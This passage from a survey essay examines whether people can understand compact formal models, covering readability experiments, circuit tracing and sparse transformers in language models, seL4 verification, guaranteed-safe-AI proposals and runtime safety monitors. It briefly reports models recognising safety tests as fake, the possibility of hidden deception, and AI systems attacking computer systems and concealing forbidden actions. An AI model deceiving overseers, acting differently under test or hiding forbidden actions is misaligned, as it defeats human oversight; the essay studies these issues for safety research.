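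A program can also search for revealing examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method for users who know what a system should do but can't write it in logic. The program compares several formulas that fit the user's answers so far, finds a sequence of events that some allow and others forbid, and asks the user whether it is acceptable. For the invented item, such a program could show blue taking the flag and staying there. Anyone who knows the rules of the game would reject this immediately, even if they had missed the problem in the formula. However, the program can only show differences between the formulas it considers, so it would miss any bad behaviour that all of them allow.

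These tools weaken the case for keeping a model short enough to read. If a program does the searching and a person judges the examples, the model can be thousands of lines long, as long as the program can handle it. The person then learns about the system from well-chosen cases but may never get an overview of it.

Claims that people understand formal models are still more common than tests of whether they do, and some newer tests measure opinions rather than understanding. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated how much machine-written specifications helped them understand a program. Their ratings were good, but that may not mean they understood the program better, since people in the capture-the-flag experiment also preferred a format that didn't improve their accuracy. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans a stricter test,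 with a question that the specification doesn't answer and a specification that contains a deliberately wrong clause. This should expose readers who answer from memory or from what they expect a specification to contain.

### Is a short model easier to understand?

None of the experiments with temporal logic varied length much, but other researchers have varied the size of simpler models. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The rule sets had between 2 and 10 lines. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

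Readers took about one second longer for each extra line in a rule set, though this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept the rules introduced added about six seconds. Readers were also roughly 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. These results suggest that giving "all four flags on" its own word, which would shorten the warehouse robot's rule, might make the rule slower to use.

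Neither length nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions, so the result applies to careful people who could already do the task. The kind of question mattered more, and people were significantly less accurate when they had to predict the effect of changing a fact. Engineers face a similar task when they predict how a system will behave in new conditions.

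*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied how people use a model and whether they notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some could see how the formula worked.

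People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight facts and their weights were worst, behind even the people who saw no formula.

However, seeing the short formula did not bring people's own estimates closer to its predictions for ordinary apartments, although following it would have made them more accurate. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't.

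All participants were shown the same predictions, so this comes close to a proper test of whether a readable model improves people's judgement. Seeing the model made them worse at oversight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, and a later experiment supports this, because the disadvantage essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. However, the participants were laypeople, and the note came from researchers who already knew which apartment would cause trouble. Somebody supervising a real system may not have such a note.

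A short model therefore makes it easier to work out what will happen in one situation, and several of the tasks that people did well were of this kind. But shortness doesn't help much with seeing everything that a model allows. The invented specification has only three parts, yet many billions of different 20-step paths satisfy it, and the reader has to notice that some of them end at the flag. The experiment with apartment prices also gives a reason to mark the exceptions in a short model, even if that makes it longer.

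## Attempts to find compact descriptions of large language models

No compact formal model of a large language model exists, so nobody can yet test whether people understand one. Researchers have compact, exact descriptions of how small networks perform narrow tasks, and rough descriptions of how large networks respond to particular prompts. They disagree about whether to keep looking for a compact, exact description of a large model.

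### Building a sparse replacement

Most units in a language model have several unrelated functions, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many units (superposition). Researchers have tried to address this by training a second network with far more units, only a few of which are active at a time, hoping that each unit will stand for something a person can name.

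Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The replacement covers only the multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each word, and not the attention layers, which move information between words. The method has five steps:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every perceptron layer. Each of its units, or "features", reads the network's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the transcoder's errors plus a penalty for active features, so it trades fidelity against simplicity.
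2. Put the transcoder in place of the perceptrons and leave the attention layers alone. This replacement model can run on any text.
3. Choose one prompt. Wherever the transcoder gets a value wrong, add a correction, called an error node. Fix the attention at the values it has in the original network. This local replacement model gives exactly the original's output, but only for that prompt.
4. Draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer. For example, if a feature has activity 4 and its connection to a second feature has weight 0.5, it adds 2 to the second feature's input.
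5. Delete the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer. Name the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original network and activated California features instead. The network then answered "Sacramento".

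The graph is a formal model because every node and connection has an exact numerical meaning, but it covers only one prompt. The simplified diagram that people read, with labels such as "Texas", is a partial description in ordinary language.

### How much the replacement leaves unexplained

The largest replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. For a smaller test network with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement with 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. Errors build up from layer to layer, and when this replacement ran without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. The test was harder than average because it included only prompts on which the original's most likely token was correct but had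 a probability below 80%.

The replacement that can run on any text is therefore a formal model with modest fidelity, and it is far too large to read. The local version has perfect fidelity on its one prompt, but only because of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. These nodes have no inputs, so we can trace all influence on the answer back to either the words of the prompt or an error node. In one example graph from the 18-layer network, 61% of the influence came from the prompt and 39% came from error nodes.

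Making the graph readable leaves out still more. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four different sizes and measured its completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

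A person could take in a graph of 27 nodes fairly quickly, but by this measure a graph that size leaves out 42% of what matters for a single answer.

Some gaps would remain even without pruning. The method takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the network attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier mention, but not that attention selected it because it had followed "Aunt". The graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. When Haiku makes up an answer, the reason may be that these features stayed off, which the graph doesn't show.

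The replacement may also compute the right values through a different mechanism from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better at predicting a change's effects in nearby layers than in distant ones.

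Successful interventions can also mislead. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its directions to the tower included taking a train to Rome. The edit had drowned out the old fact with a very strong signal instead of replacing it, so the network also answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Similarly, the answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that a Texas step influences the output, but weaker evidence that the rest of the diagram is right.

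Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues checked the features for adding two numbers below 100 on all 10,000 possible pairs, and found that they had mislabelled many of these features when they relied only on example texts. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Researchers can't check features related to refusing harmful requests this way, because they can't list all the possible inputs.

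Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

### Newer descriptions

Researchers have since worked on the missing attention. In July 2025 an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break attention down into interactions between features. In 2026 the research group OpenMOSS added readable attention units to the replacement, creating what it calls "complete replacement models". These models replace both main kinds of layer but don't necessarily reproduce everything the network does. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of networks, now draws the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

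Other researchers have returned to studying the network's own units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that perceptron units describe a network's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, an earlier kind of trained replacement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) claims that people can describe these units concisely and predict when they will be active. This is surprising because Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder features did substantially better than units on all their measures. If the newer results hold up, researchers can avoid reconstruction errors by describing the original network directly. But a unit can still have more than one role. For example, one that Tigges and colleagues studied relates mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. Even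 if every unit has a good description, the list of units still grows with the network's width and depth.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) uses a Jacobian lens to estimate which words a state inside the network makes more likely, now or later, without trying to reproduce the computation. The researchers measure how a small change at one layer alters the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, which turns any state at that layer into a ranked list of words. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

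The lens can help with oversight. During some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity, the network sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. But a list of words is a partial description that doesn't determine what the network will do. Most of the network's features lie outside what the lens captures, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy data and finds the intermediate steps of a network's reasoning more reliably, but has the same limited scope.

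### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training to make the network easier to read, whereas all the methods above try to describe networks that nobody designed to be readable. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each unit then has only a few connections, so the network has less room to spread a concept over many units.

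The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still does the task well. It froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activity, so they could no longer react to the input. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense network that predicts code equally well.

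One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first perceptron layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

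This is a compact formal model. Anyone can run it, and a person can follow every step. Gao and colleagues also checked that their circuits were necessary. When they disabled only the circuit, performance fell severely. However, the model covers only a single choice between two symbols.

A second circuit, which closes lists, shows that such a model can predict behaviour on new inputs. The network has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a nested list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2 and the network correctly writes two closing brackets. With two in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, so the network should wrongly treat a long nested list as simple. Gao and colleagues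 found that it did, and that dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. They also made the sparse network treat a simple list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

This is some of the best evidence that a readable model can reveal faults which ordinary tests miss, but it comes from one easy task. The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Knowing the task in advance also helped them decide which connections to ignore. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the simplified account leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task.

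Making a network of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. A sparse network also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of similar ability. Wider networks with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, so widening can recover some of the lost performance. But the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train the most advanced systems this way.

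They therefore also tried to link a sparse network to an existing dense one by training the sparse network together with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer networks, so they show that the idea can work but not that it works in larger networks.

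*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up by examining weights one at a time, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in dense networks. This suggests that the readability isn't limited to the 20 tasks. But the study analysed one of the sparse networks from 2025 and another trained on simple stories, so it doesn't show whether larger networks would stay readable.

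### Is full understanding still a realistic aim?

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* that large networks are complex systems, which we can't compress into explanations a person could hold in mind. The pruned graphs support this argument, since each step that made them more readable removed a good part of the explanation. Any complete description of a network must also be long enough to include the facts it stores.

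Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger against a full account of a network's internals than against a compact model of its behaviour, which doesn't have to grow with the number of weights. A short mechanistic account of some complicated behaviour in a large network should change their minds if it correctly predicts what the network does on new kinds of input. The bracket circuit has the right form, but the network and the task are both small.

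Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. By July 2025 he thought this was probably unachievable, at least in the time available, and that networks were too complex and messy for researchers to guarantee, for example, that a model isn't deceptive. If researchers understood 90% of a network, the deception could be in the other 10%. He still thinks partial understanding is valuable for testing, monitoring and investigating incidents, and he points out that no other method offers guarantees either.

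He also points to the success of simple methods. Linear probes of a network's activity detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods did. By contrast, the sparse autoencoders his team trained for one family of networks took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3. His team later set out its approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing research by its direct use for safety. It would count against this view if a detailed circuit revealed a dangerous tendency that both probes and ordinary testing had missed, particularly if this happened repeatedly.

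Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim. His most persuasive reason is that an honest network and one waiting for a chance to deceive may give the same answers, and a probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception, so only knowledge of the mechanism would reliably tell them apart. The paper by Gao and colleagues also suggests that networks of different sizes may use the same building blocks. If so, researchers could study readable networks as capable as GPT-3 to learn what to look for in larger ones. The long-list trick worked on both kinds of network, which is a small piece of evidence for shared building blocks.

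The same paper acknowledges the main risk, that capable networks may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Training larger readable networks could test this. If circuits for harder tasks stay small as the networks grow, Gao's position becomes much stronger. If the circuits grow to thousands of parts that only another AI system can follow, Hendrycks and Hiscott will have been right about human understanding, even if the circuits are accurate.

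In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that interpretability is needed. He expected AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, possibly as soon as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they work. He predicted that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of detecting most problems in its networks by 2027.

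The urgency is a good reason to do the research but not evidence that it will succeed. Amodei's figures suggest that full understanding is far off, since researchers had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized network, while even a small one might contain a billion concepts. Detecting most problems is a more modest goal. In an experiment Amodei describes, one team deliberately put a fault into a network and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. More such tests, with faults that nobody planted, would show whether detecting most problems is achievable.

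Opinion moved towards Nanda's position in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's September blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams had found different features in the same network and that many features were vaguer than their labels. According to the post, the field gave up looking for a single technique and has since become more hopeful again.

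The clearest change came from the team behind circuit tracing, one of the main groups pursuing a full understanding of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer networks can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. These reasons concern urgency, so the change doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

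Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower project that might appeal to both sides. Researchers could train a sparse network with bridges to match a large network only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, rather than try to explain everything the large network does. The result could be a compact formal model with a stated scope. Its users would still need to know whether it is accurate on inputs unlike those in training, since a network that deceives people might do so mainly on such inputs.

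## Experience with large systems designed to have a compact model

Unlike researchers who extract a model from a trained network, engineers who write a system themselves can choose the model first and build the system to fit it. The best-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that an Australian team finished verifying in 2009.

### A kernel built to match its specification

A kernel is the part of an operating system that manages memory and decides which program runs next. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers kept it small by moving as much as possible, including nearly all device drivers, into ordinary programs.

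Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels, all in the language of a tool that checks proofs:

| Level | What it describes | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each operation does | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | How each operation works, with exact data structures | 13,000 |
| Program | The 8,700 lines of C code, translated for the tool | 15,000 |

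They then proved that each level follows the one above it. For every step the C program can take, the abstract specification allows a matching step, so the specification is a sound abstraction of the program. An engineer can usually prove what is true before and after an operation by working with the 4,900-line specification and ignoring the C code.

The specification is still a third as long as the program in the same notation, so the saving in length is modest. It is also far longer than the one-paragraph specifications that people misjudged in the capture-the-flag experiments. Klein and colleagues, who wrote the specification themselves, consider its concepts simpler and faster to reason about.

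The proof has 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. That is about 40 times the length of the specification. A small program can check the proof, so nobody has to read it.

The proof covers every program that might run on the kernel, including faulty and malicious ones, because Klein and colleagues assumed that a program may do anything with the memory it can access. Seshia and colleagues expected such a permissive model of the environment to make verification useless for a car in traffic. The model works for a kernel because a kernel has to withstand any program, but a car cannot avoid every crash that other drivers might cause.

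### What a reader learns from the specification

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how much the abstract specification leaves open. The specification describes it in only a few lines. The kernel collects all the threads (running tasks) that are ready, picks any one of them and switches to it, or switches to an idle thread.

A reader learns from this that the kernel never runs a task that is waiting for something, but not which task runs next, or even whether an urgent task will ever run. Those details are in the executable specification, where the kernel looks through the tasks in order of priority and tasks with equal priority take turns.

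This is like the layered model of the warehouse robot, except that a proof guarantees the lower layer never contradicts the upper one. The reader can also see from the word "any" that the upper layer leaves a choice open.

Klein and colleagues accept the objection that a correct program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. While proving that their executable specification follows the abstract one, they made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design. They then found 144 defects while proving that the C code follows the executable specification, whereas earlier use of the kernel had uncovered only 16. The developers still test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they want.

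### What the design cost

The seL4 team had to make the kernel simple enough to verify. It handles one event at a time and checks for interruptions only at a few chosen points, so the proof doesn't have to cover every order in which events could overlap. The programmers also gave up some features of C, such as jumping to another line with "goto". These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written machine instructions, although the faster seL4 code used for this measurement was not yet part of the proof.

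Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, nine of which went into general tools. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify another kernel in six person-years.

Changes could also take a lot of work. One new operation took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a year to verify, because it broke assumptions that many other parts relied on.

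### What the proof assumes

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof does not cover about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model describes. For some kinds of processor, a separate tool now checks the finished machine code against the C program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that translated it. The blog microkerneldude points out that this also removes the risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers understood C differently.

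The proof also assumes that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor will not overwrite the kernel. If a faulty driver caused one to do so, the proof would still be valid but would no longer apply to that machine. The drivers for these devices therefore need verification too.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a case since 2009 in which the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out, including the start-up code. This is the developers' own account, but it supports the claim that the proof works, because the defects turned up where the developers had said they could.

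### Combining parts through contracts

Trustworthy Systems calls the abstract specification the kernel's contract. In general, a contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. If each component meets its contract and every assumption holds, we can work out what the whole system does without examining the inside of each component.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a detector and brakes with these contracts:

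| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Obstacles stand still and are at least 10 cm tall | It sends a stop signal when an obstacle is still at least 3 metres away |
| Brakes | The floor is dry and the robot moves at no more than 2 metres per second | The robot starts braking within 0.2 seconds of a signal and loses 2 metres per second of speed every second |

At full speed, the robot travels 0.4 metres before it starts braking and another metre before it stops, 1.4 metres in total, so it stops at least 1.6 metres from the obstacle. This argument is the same whether the detector is a laser or a neural network with a billion weights. The two contracts combine into one contract for the whole robot, which guarantees that the robot never hits an obstacle if all the assumptions in the table are true.

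Now suppose someone fits a motor that can reach 4 metres per second. The robot travels 0.8 metres before it starts braking and would need another 4 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 2.7 metres per second, faster than its old top speed. Both components met their contracts, but the brakes' assumption about speed was false.

A contract for the motor would have revealed the problem in advance, because "at most 4 metres per second" doesn't guarantee "at most 2". The seL4 proof exposed a real mismatch of this kind. The hardware that reports interruptions returns 255 when there are none. Most of the kernel's code handled this correctly, but one check tested for zero instead, so the kernel could have mistaken "no interruption" for a real one. Comparing contracts can't reveal a wet floor, however, because no component guarantees that the floor is dry.

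Contracts also save less work when components share a lot of data. About 80% of the properties in the seL4 proof concern invariants, facts that every operation has to preserve. For example, if the kernel keeps a list of tasks, the team has to show that no other part of the kernel damages the list. This is why a small change could take a year to verify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for AI. It has three parts:

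1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

The world model and the specification can each be more or less ambitious. The world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can read, a set of causal models that experts have fully checked, or a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. The specification might cover one narrow property, such as not hitting anything, or, at the extreme, everything that people want.

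This proposal doesn't require a compact model of the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee can hold even if the system remains impossible to interpret. People would instead need to understand the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows.

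Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would show that a sufficiently accurate world model is possible. But that model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can read. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. This keeps the model readable but brings back the problem with the car in traffic.

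### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme's original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine teams developing such guarantees for safety-critical uses.

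ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the same abilities soon. Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

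The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, and confirms that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. Ammann points to earlier American research in which verified components, including seL4, withstood determined attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further call that pairs each team with attackers who use AI tools and may find false assumptions that a proof can't reveal.

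Most of this work uses AI to verify conventional software, the use of formal methods that Hatfield-Dodds favours, rather than to verify AI. ARIA changed its plan mainly because of timing and politics, so the change doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But it means the programme will produce less evidence about physical systems before it ends in late 2027.

Ammann expects that under the new plan, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The experiments with human readers suggest that this will be harder than producing specifications that look clear.

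### Can AI write the models?

Far more systems could have a formal model if AI systems could write accurate ones for existing software. *SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eleven real systems in which many processes or computers work at the same time. An AI system had to describe each in TLA+, a language whose models consist of variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them.

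The simplest system is a spinlock, which lets only one thread at a time use some shared data while the others keep trying. A model of it needs three actions: start trying, acquire the lock and release it. One of the hardest is the part of the database Etcd that uses Raft. Raft is a method for keeping several computers' records in agreement even when some fail.

Cheng and colleagues scored each model in four ways. They checked whether its syntax was valid, how many of its actions ran without errors, how many of the real program's recorded actions it reproduced, and how many required properties held in it. The third score is a measure of fidelity. Claude Sonnet 4, generally the best of the four AI models they tested, got these results:

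| Task | Valid syntax | Runs without errors | Matches the program | Properties hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft, written directly | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd Raft, translated statement by statement | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |

In the last row, the model reproduced just 15% of Etcd's actions, so its good result in the final column is weak evidence that Etcd itself is nearly free of faults. Cheng and colleagues noticed that AI systems sometimes imitated well-known TLA+ models from their training data, describing what that kind of program usually does and leaving out what was particular to the one they were given.

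An AI system that saw only records of the programs' behaviour, not their code, never produced a model that passed the second test. A model's length was a poor guide to its quality. The generated model of one simple lock had 219 lines, more than the 186 lines of the program itself. For ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of computers, 141 lines were meant to describe 5,360 lines of code.

These scores come from AI models released between May and August 2025. Later ones are much better at programming, so the low scores for Etcd are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line collection of biology software without help, a job that might take a person between two and 17 weeks. But rewriting a program is a different task from deciding which details to leave out of a formal model. Imperfect formal models can also be useful, and those in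 the 2025 test reproduced known bugs in five systems.

### Making the surroundings easier to model

Engineers can also simplify the environment a system works in. Programs that collect information from websites once had to interpret pages designed for people. Many websites now offer a separate interface with a fixed format, so programs that use it no longer need to interpret those pages. Similarly, a warehouse could keep people out of a robot's area, mark the robot's paths on the floor and put a radio tag on everything that might block them. The robot would then need a tag reader instead of a camera and a neural network.

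Some advocates of formal verification want to extend this idea to entire factories or economic zones where machines make all the decisions. Engineers would design the interior so that machines can easily reason about it, and would write a precise contract for what goes in and comes out. People would only need to understand the contract.

This could make verification much easier, and the tagged warehouse might also make the robot easier for people to understand. A fully automatic factory might not be easier to understand, because its software could be in a language that no person can read. The contract could also be hard to write, because it would have to describe the product and rule out harm to the surroundings, such as toxic fumes, and somebody would have to think of every such harm. Many uses of AI don't allow this simplification. For example, an assistant that talks to the public can't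 work in a building without people.

### The parts that stay outside the model

The main objection to all these proposals is that the compact model leaves out the parts most likely to fail. In the robot example, the contract states that the detector works, but if the detector is a neural network, nobody may be able to prove this. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that every verified system also depends on some assumptions about the physical world that no proof can establish.

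One reply is to limit the harm the learned part can do. Ammann describes a main controller combined with a monitor and a backup controller. A neural network could choose the robot's route and speed, while a short program calculates the robot's stopping distance and brakes when an obstacle gets that close. At 4 metres per second this distance is 4.8 metres. Engineers then have to verify only the short program, the brakes and the distance sensor. Mistakes by the network may waste time, but they can't cause a collision with a stationary obstacle.

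This works because stopping is safe and the danger is easy to measure. Stopping isn't safe for an aircraft in mid-air, and a chatbot has no equivalent of a stopping distance to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so a monitor for harmful advice might need to be as complicated as the chatbot.

The proof also doesn't cover the sensor. Engineers can add a second sensor. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses are caused by poor light that makes both fail at once, both will miss at least one obstacle in 2,000.

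For some learned components, engineers may be able to prove a useful property without understanding the network. Suppose a network steers the robot to its charger, and we can show that the distance to the charger always shrinks by at least 10 cm per second. From 20 metres away, the robot must arrive within 200 seconds, whatever path it takes. Mathematicians call a quantity that always falls like this a Lyapunov function. Ammann hopes that AI will find such functions for much more complicated systems, because checking one is far easier than finding it. The proof would still rely on a model of how the robot moves.

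Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Experience with seL4 supports this, because its developers knew in advance where defects could still appear. However, their list of assumptions is short because people designed the hardware and its connection to the kernel. A list for an AI system that advises the public could be too long to check.

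Engineers can test some assumptions while the system runs. If the warehouse robot usually stops within 1.4 metres but one day needs 1.8, the floor may be wet, and the robot can lower its speed limit before it meets an obstacle it can't avoid. This works only for assumptions that somebody has thought of and found a way to measure.
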